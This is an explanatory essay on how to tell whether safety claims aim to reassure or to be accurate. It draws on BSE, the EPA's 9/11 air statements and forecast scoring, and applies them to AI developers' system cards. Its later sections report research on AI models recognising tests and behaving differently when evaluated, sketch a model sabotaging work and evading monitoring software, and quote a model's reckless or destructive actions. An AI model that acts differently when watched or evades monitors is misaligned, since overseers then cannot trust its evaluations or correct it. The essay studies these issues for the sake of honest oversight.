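# How to tell whether a company's safety claims aim to reassure or to be accurate

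## What risk communication is and what its speakers want

Risk communication is the exchange of information about hazards between the people who create, study or regulate them and the people who may be harmed by them. Its subjects have included nuclear plants, pesticides, medicines, food and, more recently, artificial intelligence. In *Improving Risk Communication* (1989), the US National Research Council described it as an interactive process among individuals, groups and institutions. The council also identified a persistent difficulty, which is that the people most motivated to talk about a risk often have the greatest stake in what others decide about it. A company that sells a risky product usually knows more about the danger than its customers do, and may lose money if they become afraid.

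Suppose that a factory's solvent has reached the groundwater of a nearby town. The owner might issue a statement written to calm people:

"Your water is safe to drink. Every well we tested last month was within the legal limit, and you would take in more solvent by painting a bedroom than by drinking tap water for a year."

Or the owner might issue one written to inform them:

"We tested nine of the town's fourteen wells last month. All nine were within the legal limit of 5 parts per billion. The highest reading was 4.1, up from 2.6 a year ago, and we do not know why it is rising. We will publish results for the other five wells on 3 March."

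Both statements are invented. Nobody can yet confirm the calming statement's opening sentence, but the rest may be literally true. A resident who reads it will still assume that the owner has tested all the wells and that nothing is changing. The informative statement also includes the comforting fact that nine wells are within the limit, but it adds the facts that give cause for concern. After reading it, a family on one of the untested wells might reasonably buy bottled water until March. The owner could have issued the calming statement unchanged if the highest reading had been 0.3 or 4.9.

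Communication aimed at reassurance consists of statements chosen for how much they lower concern, whatever the evidence shows, while communication aimed at accuracy consists of statements chosen so that the audience's beliefs match the speaker's evidence, including its gaps. The choice need not be deliberate. Fischhoff (1995) points out in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* that people may simply present the perspective that makes sense to them, and that they have little incentive to look for another if that one serves their interests. A press officer who has never lied can make a draft more reassuring by cutting a rising trend, even if the only reason for the cut was that the trend seemed confusing.

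### Informing, influencing, calming

Practitioners recognise more aims than these two. Public health researcher Noel Brewer lists sharing information, changing beliefs and changing behaviour in his chapter on goals in *Communicating Risks and Benefits* (2011), a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a summary on the EA Forum, adds building trust in the institutions that manage a risk and letting the people affected take part in decisions.

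None of these aims is suspect in itself. When some American eggs carried a risk of salmonella, the FDA told people not to eat eggs from certain facilities, and Brewer notes that having consumers ponder the pros and cons was "not on the table". That message pushed people towards an action and was faithful to the evidence. Britain's Food Standards Agency, for which McEntaggart, Etienne and Hunt (2019) wrote the review *Communicating Risk*, tries both to change behaviour and to support informed decisions. Calming people can be equally honest when the evidence does not support their fears. A message becomes suspect when its speakers choose which evidence to show according to the effect they want.

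How a speaker defines success therefore matters. The National Research Council observed that a risk message succeeds for its source when it brings about what the source wants. An antidrug campaign fronted by athletes can do that without teaching teenagers anything about heroin. In the council's view, risk communication as a whole succeeds only when it raises people's understanding and satisfies them that they are adequately informed. It is easy to substitute the sponsor's standard for the public's. Brewer's chapter quotes the council as holding that a risk communication succeeds to the extent that it contributes to what its sponsor desires, but the council's own chapter on purposes describes this as how advocates in a public debate judge their messages. Brewer also quotes the stricter standard a few pages later. A company that adopts the sponsor's standard can count it as a success when a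 town stops asking questions about its wells, even if the water is contaminated.

The introduction to the FDA guide distinguishes risk communication from public relations by its "commitment to accuracy and its avoidance of spin". By that definition, the calming statement about the wells would not count as risk communication. The council's wider definition covers both statements, so it suits an outsider who does not yet know which kind they are reading.

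### Aim and truth

A speaker's aim is separate from the truth of what the speaker says, as the British government's handling of BSE, or "mad cow disease", shows. For years ministers and officials told the public that beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably passed to humans as variant CJD, a fatal brain illness. A public inquiry under Lord Phillips reported in October 2000, and the agriculture minister, Nick Brown (2000), set out its findings in *Statement by the Rt Hon Nick Brown at the BSE Inquiry Report*. The inquiry found that the government had not lied, because it had believed the risk to humans was remote and worried greatly about an alarmist over-reaction, but that the "campaign of reassurance was a mistake".

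The government had other reasons for wanting calm. The Los Angeles Times, in *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says*, described a policy of "sedation" that served to prevent consumer panic and protect beef exports. Lord Phillips, quoted in The Independent, found concealment only in the first six months after the disease was discovered. After that, officials failed to give a balanced account. They kept telling people that beef was safe without always adding that its safety depended on removing potentially infective parts of the animal. Brown reported that nobody told the people who had to carry out and enforce the precautions that humans might be at risk.

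If the risk had turned out to be nil, the campaign would still have had the same aim, but there would probably have been no inquiry. A company that publishes everything it knows will also sometimes be wrong, because even the most sophisticated risk analyses are, in Fischhoff's phrase, "exercises in disciplined guesswork". A forecaster who gives a flood one chance in ten has not misled anyone if the flood comes. Only a run of forecasts can show the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

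Wording seldom reveals whether a message aims to reassure or to be accurate. The National Research Council arranged the techniques used in risk messages on a spectrum from pure information to deception. Many of them, such as highlighting some facts or comparing one risk with another, are useful to both honest explainers and manipulators. Even an honest explainer has to leave some facts out to keep a message short enough for lay readers. The council cites an experiment on a hypothetical vaccine that cuts the chance of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine more attractive when it was described as giving complete protection against one of two equally likely virus strains than when it was described as working in half of all cases. Both descriptions give the same reduction in risk, and neither is obviously neutral. The council added that sources know recipients struggle to tell informing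 from persuading, and sometimes "attempt to persuade in the guise of informing". Outsiders therefore have to infer the aim from the organisation's conduct: what it concluded in private, whether it changes its statements when the evidence changes, and whom it allows to check its claims.

### How the field developed

Practitioners recognized these problems slowly. Baruch Fischhoff, a decision scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the field's first twenty years as a series of stages, each with a slogan that begins "All we have to do is". He called the account speculative because nobody had documented the history systematically, but it holds up well as a list of tempting mistakes.

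At first, experts concentrate on getting the numbers right and see no need to speak. If the risk later becomes an issue, their silence looks like concealment. They then release the numbers without explanation, which confuses people and makes the experts look out of touch. After that they explain the numbers, often far too many of them. Fischhoff recommends choosing what to explain based on what the audience has to decide. He cites work by Merz on carotid endarterectomy, an operation on the arteries of the neck, which showed that only a few of the many possible side effects made any practical difference to the choice. On this view, physicians should hide nothing, but their first duty is to make sure that the patient understands those few. Speakers who aim to be accurate also leave things out, and the test is whether the omissions would have changed the listener's decision.

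The aim to reassure is easiest to see in the next stage, when communicators compare the new risk with one that people already accept. In Fischhoff's standard form, a company argues that the technology it promotes is no riskier than something the listener already does. The bedroom paint in the calming statement is one such comparison. The argument fails because people take risks to get benefits, so someone may sensibly accept a large risk that brings a large benefit and refuse a small one that brings none. In their 1988 manual of risk comparisons for chemical plant managers, Peter Sandman, Vincent Covello and Paul Slovic repeatedly warned, in capitals, that using the data to argue this way could severely damage the managers' credibility.

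Communicators who have learned that much go on to show people the benefits, treat them courteously, and finally make them partners, with a say early enough to affect the analysis. At each stage, they keep using the skills they learned earlier. Courtesy helps, since an audience can mistake a speaker's stage fright for discomfort with the facts, but delivering inadequate content smoothly makes matters worse. Fischhoff hoped that good communication would, at best, lead to "fewer, but better conflicts". He did not expect it to end disputes and did not think it should, because some people really are getting a bad deal.

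### Hazard and outrage

Calming people became Sandman's profession. A consultant who had done research at Rutgers University, he stated his formula in the *EPA Journal* in 1987, and Sandman (1993), in *Responding to Community Outrage*, set it out at length:

Risk = Hazard + Outrage

Hazard is what risk assessors call risk, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Outrage is everything else that worries people. Sandman focuses on twelve components of it, including whether the risk is voluntary, familiar and fair, who controls it, and whether the people responsible deserve trust. The plus sign in "Risk = Hazard + Outrage" is a simplification. For technical readers he writes R = f(H, O), meaning only that risk depends on both. AIHA (2024), the industrial hygienists' association that first published Sandman's book, recalled that the formula confused a fair number of people, partly because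 professionals already used "hazard" in another sense.

Sandman starts from the claim that if a long list of hazards is ranked by how many people they kill in a year, and again by how much they upset people, the two rankings correlate at about 0.2. Squaring that figure shows that one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variance in the other. The book has no footnotes, so a reader cannot trace the number to its data, and a low correlation does not show what causes what. Sandman holds that people mostly judge a thing dangerous because it upsets them, rather than the other way round. He supports this with a thought experiment, which rests on a fair guess about how audiences would react. In it, an expert convinces a calm audience that broccoli is more carcinogenic than dioxin, but the audience still wants the government to regulate the dioxin.

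If Sandman is right, a company that wants people to see a hazard as small should work on their outrage before it explains any data. His methods include apologising for past failures, acknowledging current problems, sharing control and giving critics credit for the improvements they forced. A candid company might do all of this anyway, but Sandman (2025) writes in *Does Outrage Management Belong in the Public Engagement Toolkit?* that lowering outrage lowers perceived hazard whether the organisation is "right or wrong, honest or dishonest". The person running a public meeting wants residents calm enough to weigh the evidence, while the company paying for the meeting would often be happy with apathy, and the same apology serves both aims. Activists who want people to see a hazard as high do the reverse and upset them first.

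Sandman does set limits on calming people. On his website, he sorts risk communication into four tasks: alert people when hazard is high and outrage low, calm them when hazard is low and outrage high, help them cope when both are high, and hold a conversation when both are middling. In *Managing Justified Outrage*, Sandman (2008) says that calming a community about something truly dangerous is unethical and unlikely to work. In his 2025 essay, he explains that calm people will assess the evidence and discover that they were right to be upset.

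This defence is hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory. If people's perception of a hazard depends far more on outrage than on the facts, those whom a company has calmed should tend to see a real hazard as small. Sandman exempts very high hazards, where people are dying in the streets, but that helps little with a danger that has not struck yet. Even calm people need evidence to assess a hazard, and the company may hold most of it. Sandman also disclaims any expertise in risk assessment, so a consultant in his position will often have to take the client's word that a hazard is low enough to justify calming people. His view of the trade is still useful because he worked for activists before he worked for corporations. Sandman (2006) wrote that companies and activists both lie only occasionally but routinely mislead without lying. An outsider who checks only for false statements will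 therefore miss most of the misleading ones.

### Who speaks about AI risk

In artificial intelligence, the main speakers are the developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model abilities trigger which safeguards. It might, for example, require tighter security before the release of a model that could give real help with a biological weapon. A system card, published with a particular model, describes that model's tests and safeguards. A risk report is the developer's written argument about how much danger its models pose. Because a framework makes commitments in advance, readers can check later system cards and risk reports against it. Outside reviewers are organisations other than the developer that examine its models or safety claims. They include the research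 group METR and Britain's AI Security Institute, and they often depend on the developer for access.

These documents usually serve more than one purpose. The National Research Council noticed that regulators' staff, at the end of a rule-making, have to write a document that both summarises the evidence and justifies the decision. A system card similarly reports test results and, because it is published alongside a launch, helps to defend that launch. Unlike the solvent maker, AI developers often warn the public about their own product, so their alarming statements need as much scrutiny as their reassuring ones.

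A company also speaks through several groups of people, whose aims may differ. Researchers who run the tests have colleagues at other laboratories who can spot an inflated claim. The press office writes announcements and answers journalists, and its managers care about the coverage. Lawyers and executives may alter the work of both. Job titles do not settle anyone's aim, since researchers can own shares in the company or be attached to the project, and some press officers care a great deal about accuracy. The National Research Council advised organisations to make sure that their own risk experts have a voice in the public message as well as in the assessment behind it, which would be unnecessary if the message always matched the assessment. When a worrying test result appears deep in a system card and the launch announcement leaves it out, the researchers may have aimed to be accurate and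 the press office to reassure. An outsider who attributes a single aim to "the company" would then be wrong about one of them.

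## What makes a safety claim accurate

An outsider who can't tell what a company's aim is can still examine its claims. A safety claim is accurate when it is specific enough to be wrong, the speaker's confidence fits the evidence, and the speaker has left out nothing that would change the reader's mind. Claims often meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, the solvent maker's remark about the tested wells was specific and well supported but left out the untested ones.

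### Claims that could turn out to be wrong

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released on 3 September, says "we significantly strengthened our protections" against harmful cyber actions. The claim gives no starting level and no amount, so almost nothing that happened later could contradict it. OpenAI (2026) also published scores in the model's system card for HealthBench, a test of how models handle health questions. It corrected them on 22 September because it had misconfigured the test. Nobody could correct the claim about protections this way, because it contains no figure.

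A safety claim needs a clearly defined event as well as a number. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) gives the example of a forecast that an Atlantic ocean current is very unlikely to undergo "a large abrupt transition" this century. Two readers may disagree about the forecast because they understand "very unlikely" differently, or because they differ on what counts as large and abrupt. "Catastrophic", "concerning" and "meaningful help" are similarly vague in claims about AI.

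Budescu and his colleagues focused on the probability words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gives these words fixed meanings: "unlikely" is a probability below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10%, "likely" above 66% and "very likely" above 90%. The researchers showed 223 volunteers thirteen sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also open the panel's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range printed beside each probability word.

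Volunteers who saw no numbers in the sentences gave "very unlikely" a median reading of 33%, the same as for "unlikely". With a range printed beside the words, the median fell to 17%, still above the official ceiling. Being able to look up the definitions helped only slightly. Even with the ranges printed in the sentences, 41% of the best estimates fell outside the official meaning, compared with 53% without them. Budescu (2016) later advised the IPCC to print a range every time it uses one of the terms.

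Readers tended to misread the words as closer to the middle of the scale. A company that writes "very unlikely" when it means 2% may therefore worry readers more than it intended, so vague words don't reliably calm people. They do protect the company, because if the event happens, it can point out that unlikely things sometimes happen, and nobody can show that it meant 2% rather than 30%. When Anthropic changed its label for the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" in 2026, readers could tell from the labels that it thought the risk was higher, but not how much higher.

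The wording of a probability also directs readers' attention to reasons why an event will or won't happen. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, participants took "unlikely" to mean about a 19% chance on average, and "a small possibility" about 15%. Yet when they completed a sentence about a flood, 91% of those who read "unlikely" picked a reason why it would not happen, compared with 21% of those who read "a small possibility". The paper also cites a computer game in which players evacuated less often when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told it had "a small probability". It is less clear that the wording changes how worried people are. In a later experiment, 802 people who read forecasts of global warming were about equally concerned whichever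 phrase they saw.

### Scoring a forecaster

If a speaker does give numbers, outsiders can check them against events. Things that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance, for example, happen about 20% of the time. The usual way to score a set of forecasts is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared error, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

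Suppose two forecasters, Rosa and Karl, estimate the chance that each of ten AI models will have a serious security incident within three months of its release. Karl says 5% for every model. Rosa says 20% for five models and 60% for the five she thinks are riskier. Four models then have incidents, one in Rosa's lower group and three in her higher group.

| Forecast | Models | Incidents | Sum of squared errors |
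|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa, 20% | 5 | 1 | (1 × 0.64) + (4 × 0.04) = 0.80 |
| Rosa, 60% | 5 | 3 | (3 × 0.16) + (2 × 0.36) = 1.20 |
| Karl, 5% | 10 | 4 | (4 × 0.9025) + (6 × 0.0025) = 3.625 |

Rosa's score is 2.00 / 10 = 0.20 and Karl's is 3.625 / 10 = 0.36. Karl would have done better by saying 50% every time, which always scores 0.25. Someone who said 40% for every model would have been perfectly calibrated too, but would have scored 0.24, worse than Rosa, because the Brier score also depends on how well a forecaster tells riskier models from safer ones.

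Ten events are enough to discredit Karl. If 5% had been right each time and the incidents were independent, four or more would occur in only about one in a thousand such runs. But ten events are far too few to establish that Rosa is well calibrated, since a worse forecaster could match her record by luck.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes works poorly for the events people fear most. If one company puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000, then after ten years without a catastrophe both will have nearly perfect scores, and the company with the lower estimate will score slightly better. But if the true chance were 1 in 100 a year, there would still be about a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe. The lowest estimate will keep scoring best until a disaster happens, which is too late for the score to be much use.

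Companies can, however, forecast events that happen more often than catastrophes. Before a model finishes training, its developer could publish its estimate of the chance that the model will pass a given threshold on a hacking test. It could also forecast how many incidents it will report next quarter, or how many near misses, such as an agent getting past one safeguard before another stops it. These forecasts are relevant to catastrophe because a disaster would probably require several such failures in a row. If a model would have to attempt sabotage, evade the monitoring software and then avoid being noticed by staff, the overall probability is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. Testers can stage the early steps often enough to score forecasts about them.

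A company that forecasts ordinary incidents accurately may still be wrong about extraordinary ones. It may also be able to control the result, since it can record fewer near misses by looking less hard for them. These forecasts are useful only if the company decides beforehand what counts as an incident and who counts them. Even so, if a developer's forecasts of its own test results are regularly too low, outsiders have reason to distrust its reassurances about larger risks.

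### "No evidence of harm"

Companies and officials often give no numbers and say instead that there is no evidence of harm. This can mean that somebody searched hard and found nothing, that the search was too weak to find anything, or that nobody searched. Arguing against a California AI bill, Representative Zoe Lofgren and others wrote that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" in the form of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) replies that delaying transparency rules for lack of evidence is counterproductive, because the rules would help produce that evidence. This is persuasive where companies hold most of the data. The lawmakers' point also had some merit, since a harm that had not happened might never happen, but the models then in use could not provide much evidence about the dangers of more capable ones.

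The size of a search for harm limits what its result can prove. In the 1990s, surgical teams trying new keyhole operations reported that none of their patients had died or suffered complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of a simple rule for interpreting such results in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If an event has not occurred in n patients, and n is above about 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

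The rule is easy to derive. Let p be the chance of harm in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

For 300 tests without harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm is 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were above 1%, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no harm in 300 tests. This does not mean that the rate is 1%, or that there is a 95% chance that it is lower. If people send a model a million requests a day, 300 tests without harm are compatible with almost 10,000 harmful answers daily. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without harm.

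Whether a clean result, meaning a test that finds no harmful answers, is reassuring depends on how common the feared harm would be. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a test should shift the odds between a suspected harm rate and a rate half as high, using 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench. If the suspected rate is 1%, a clean result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Even a result with one harmful answer would favour the lower rate, because about five would be expected at the higher one. If the suspected rate is 0.1%, a clean result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. At 0.01%, a clean result shifts them by less than 3%, while one harmful answer nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate.

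Kaur concludes that clean test results can give good evidence about common harms and almost none about very rare ones, unless testers find a more informative method than asking many questions. In one illustration, a team of attackers can draw harmful behaviour out of 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a single failed attempt raises the odds that a model is safe by a factor of nine. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about whether a model is safe, however high its success rate.

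A safety claim can also be too pessimistic. If ten routine operations pass without a death, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is 26%, but a surgeon who quoted that figure would frighten patients needlessly, since the results of thousands of similar operations are available. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that in such cases it is "better to be candid than conservative": analysts should start from everything they already know and report the full range of uncertainty, rather than present the 95% limit as a cautious estimate. For a new AI model, that knowledge would include how its predecessors behaved. This is sound advice, but a developer who follows it also has to publish the starting assumption, because when a test for a rare harm finds no cases, that assumption largely determines the estimate.

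### When the tests differ from real use

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent and resemble what happens after release. Three hundred rewordings of one dangerous request come closer to one trial than to 300. Testers who use only short English conversations learn little about a model that will work unsupervised for hours in Korean. Developers may also stop testing when the results look good, which makes an ordinary 95% limit too optimistic. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses this last problem with a limit on the chance of a new kind of failure that remains valid whenever testers stop. The basic method still requires testers to draw every test independently from the same population of inputs.

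Readers may forget such assumptions even when statisticians state them. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) calculates limits on the chance that an AI agent completes a dangerous task within a set number of attempts, and warns that people may misuse these limits as unconditional safety claims. Audits do not test the assumptions behind the limits, and changing those assumptions can change the result substantially.

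AI developers face a difficulty that surgeons and solvent makers do not, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark whose corresponding authors work for the British government, describes how this can distort results in both directions. A model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation will have no consequences. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. Of 300 clean trials, only about 30 would be evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit on its failure rate would rise from 1% to about 10%. If it recognised all 300, the trials would set no upper limit on that rate.

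Models seem able to tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. For every model, it scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 system card for Mythos 5 that the model's rates of awareness were "significant, and not always verbalized". Counting how often a model remarks that it is in a test would therefore underestimate how often it is aware of being tested.

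It is less certain how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites Hua and colleagues, who deliberately trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, so this can happen, even if it is not usual. An outside evaluator once declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the tests. That result is awkward for a developer preparing a launch, but more accurate than a clean score. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, recommends that anyone basing a safety claim on a benchmark specify which kind of awareness they measured. At the least, a developer who reports 300 clean trials should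 also report how many the model appeared to recognise as tests.

### True statements that mislead

A company can give exact figures with suitable confidence and still mislead people by choosing which facts to report. Psychologists call this paltering, which differs from staying silent because it uses true statements to create a false impression.

In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) tested how well misleading people with true statements works. In one experiment, 80 students each played a landowner negotiating face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial building than for housing, and the buyer intended to build commercially. When the owner asked about this, some buyers told the truth and some lied. Others answered that they had only ever developed residential property before, which was true within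 the exercise.

| Buyer's answer | Owners who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The palter worked almost as well as the lie. When the owners learned the real plan, they judged the palterers almost as harshly as the liars, rating the palterers' honesty at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 2.3 for the liars and 6.0 for the truthful buyers.

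People who palter judge it less harshly. In an online experiment, 550 people each imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start and answering a buyer who asked about past problems. Of those who could tell the truth or palter by praising how well the car had started in the cold last week, 71% paltered. Of those who could tell the truth or lie, 55% lied, even though the lie offered a better chance of a sale. Participants rated the palter as much more ethical than the lie. A press officer could feel the same way about a misleading sentence that is literally true.

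One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, later faced accusations of fabricating data in other research, which Gino denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where Gino's collaborators record who gathered the data for this paper, three of the other four authors state that Gino helped collect data only for its survey of executives, and the fourth does not know. The two experiments described here do not depend on that survey, but they involve one seller, one buyer and one hidden fact, whereas the reader of a 200-page system card has no obvious question to ask.

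A reader can start by checking how many tests the company ran, which ones it dropped, how earlier models did, and whether customers received the version it tested. Suppose a developer reports that one team of testers had no successful attacks, but leaves out a second team that succeeded on the first afternoon. Every word of the report is true, but under Fischhoff's test for omissions, it is inaccurate as a safety claim if customers would have chosen differently after learning about the second team.

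### Evidence before audits

After a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents misbehaved, many people in the industry proposed that outside groups should verify companies' safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that this is premature. She says companies' claims about the risk of humanity losing control of AI systems are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra works at METR, one of the organisations that would do the verifying, but she was writing in her own name.

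Safety claims are hard to make accurate partly because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have only taught the models to do well on those tests. It is also hard to limit the risk even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve AI research will suddenly produce far more capable ones. An auditor who checked a company's current claims against its current evidence could find that they matched and still learn little about the danger.

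Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence first. Investigators would form hypotheses, look for ways to test them and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they could, so that readers could reach their own conclusions. Companies could then copy methods that worked elsewhere, and independent scientists, who gain far less from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could also tell a rigorous investigator from one too friendly to the company. Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff will leave gaps, and mentions that METR did not publish the prompts it used when investigating an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

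*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes a similar complaint about tests of dangerous abilities. It argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain how their results, many of which look like strong performances on biology and hacking, show that the models are safe. In those cases, the companies present some evidence but leave out the reasoning that connects it to their conclusion.

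If a company gathers evidence before writing its claims, as Cotra proposes, it can choose the claims that its results happen to support. Medical researchers try to prevent this by registering the question before the trial. Kaur's calculations also show that a developer can work out what a test could prove before running it, at least for harms that are common and easy to recognise. Cotra's case is strongest for loss of control, where nobody yet knows which test to register, but companies could make checkable claims about leaked passwords or deleted files now.

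### A vague sentence rewritten

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, contains this statement in its executive summary: "Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties". A summary has to be brief, and this one introduces a set of tests. Taken by itself, though, the sentence leaves open which earlier models Anthropic had in mind, what it would have found concerning and how hard it looked. A checkable version might read as follows, with invented figures:

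"We gave Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 3,000 office tasks, drawn at random from customers' use in June. Opus 5 deleted or changed files without permission in 6 tasks, and Opus 4.8 in 9. Opus 5 appeared to recognise 700 of the tasks as tests, and 5 of its 6 failures came from the other 2,300. We estimate a 10% chance that its failure rate in customers' use will exceed 0.5% in the 90 days after release. We will publish the count by 30 November, whatever it is. We have not tested tasks that last more than a day."

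Another laboratory could repeat the comparison, and by December anyone could add the forecast to Anthropic's Brier score. A careful reader would notice that the gap between 6 and 9 could easily be chance, so the result gives no good reason to think the new model is safer than the old one. A customer planning to leave the model running for a week would learn that nobody had tested it for that.

The same approach works for statements that make a company look bad. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic admitted that the model "does sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions". This sounds candid, but "sometimes" could mean one task in ten or one in a million.

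Even the rewritten claim could be true but misleading. Anthropic might have tested twenty kinds of misbehaviour and reported only on file deletion because the model did well on that test. To rule that out, it would have to publish the list of behaviours before running the tests and then report the results for all of them.

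## Whether reassurance works and whether candour costs trust

A press officer at Anthropic could object that the rewritten claim about Claude Opus 5 would frighten customers for no good reason. Six mishaps in 3,000 tasks is a low rate, but a newspaper could still build a headline on it. Governments and companies have long defended reassurance in this way, and the full argument runs as follows:

1. People overreact when they learn about a danger.
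2. Their overreaction does harm, sometimes more than the danger would.
3. Experts know better than the public how large the danger is.
4. Experts should therefore calm people, even if that means leaving out alarming facts.

The first three statements are each sometimes true. The fourth also depends on the assumption that reassurance works better than a full account, even after people find out what the experts left out.

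### Panic and overreaction

Sociologists who study disasters have found little panic, although officials often say that they are preventing it. In *Panic*, Lee Clarke (2002) reviewed five decades of research on floods, earthquakes and tornadoes and concluded that people rarely lose control and often help strangers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that after aircraft hit the World Trade Center in 2001, about 99% of the people below the floors of impact got out, which they could hardly have done if they had fought each other on the stairs.

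People can also overreact without panicking. In October 1995 British drug regulators warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2007) report in *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* that the risk rose from about 1 woman in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, although pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than the pills did. An estimated 13,000 additional abortions followed in England and Wales the next year.

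The pill scare strongly supports the first two steps of the argument, but not the fourth. The regulators' warning was true, but it frightened women because it gave them a ratio without the small numbers behind it. When people overreact because they lack a fact, the obvious remedy is to supply it. Adding "from 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000" would have calmed most of the women and told them more.

### When the experts are unsure

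British ministers believed they had expert backing when they told people that beef was safe. In February 1989 a working party under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood reported that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, largely because sheep had suffered from a related disease, scrapie, for about two centuries, apparently without infecting anyone. It added that if this judgement was wrong, the implications would be extremely serious. According to Lord Phillips's inquiry, officials later cited the report as though it had settled the matter scientifically, when the working party had given a provisional opinion.

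In May 1990 vets identified a similar disease in a Siamese cat in Bristol, which suggested that the infection might pass between species more easily than the comparison with scrapie implied. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, and the chief medical officer responded to this evidence against their position by sounding more certain. Within days, Gummer offered a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of television cameras, and the chief medical officer said that everyone could eat British beef safely.

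The campaign may also have weakened the government's own precautions, since reassurance can make the people responsible for controlling a danger less careful. In November 1989 the government banned brain, spinal cord and some other cattle offal from human food, but the slaughterhouse staff who had to remove them had heard the same reassurances as everyone else. In 1995 inspectors making surprise visits found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses.

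On 20 March 1996 ministers told Parliament about ten people with a new form of CJD, now called variant CJD. A week later the European Union banned exports of British beef, so years of reassurance had not protected the trade either. The inquiry found that the public felt betrayed and had lost confidence in official statements about risk. Variant CJD has killed 178 people in Britain, but many of them probably ate infected meat before anyone could have warned them, so the number of deaths does not measure the harm done by the reassurance campaign.

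The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reassured people before it had the relevant measurements. On 18 September 2001, a week after the twin towers collapsed, its administrator, Christine Todd Whitman, told New Yorkers that "their air is safe to breathe". The agency's inspector general, its internal auditor, found in *EPA's Response to the World Trade Center Collapse* (2003) that the agency did not have enough data for such a blanket statement. It lacked monitoring results for several pollutants, including particulate matter and PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. About a quarter of the dust samples it had collected by then exceeded its own benchmark of 1% asbestos.

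The inspector general also compared drafts of the agency's press releases with the published versions. The White House Council on Environmental Quality had persuaded the agency to add reassuring statements and delete cautionary ones. One draft reported that dust from Water Street, in the financial district, contained higher levels of asbestos. The published release said instead that new samples confirmed that the outdoor air met workplace standards and was no cause for public concern. The inspector general listed national security and the desire to reopen Wall Street among the influences on these statements.

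Whitman's defenders replied that the statement concerned the outdoor air in the surrounding area. The agency had told workers on the rubble to wear respirators. In late 2002 the agency's scientists concluded in a draft assessment that, after the first few days, the outdoor air was unlikely to have harmed people living nearby. Even if they were right, nobody could have known it on 18 September. And a family returning to a flat covered in dust would not have guessed that "their air" meant only the air outdoors.

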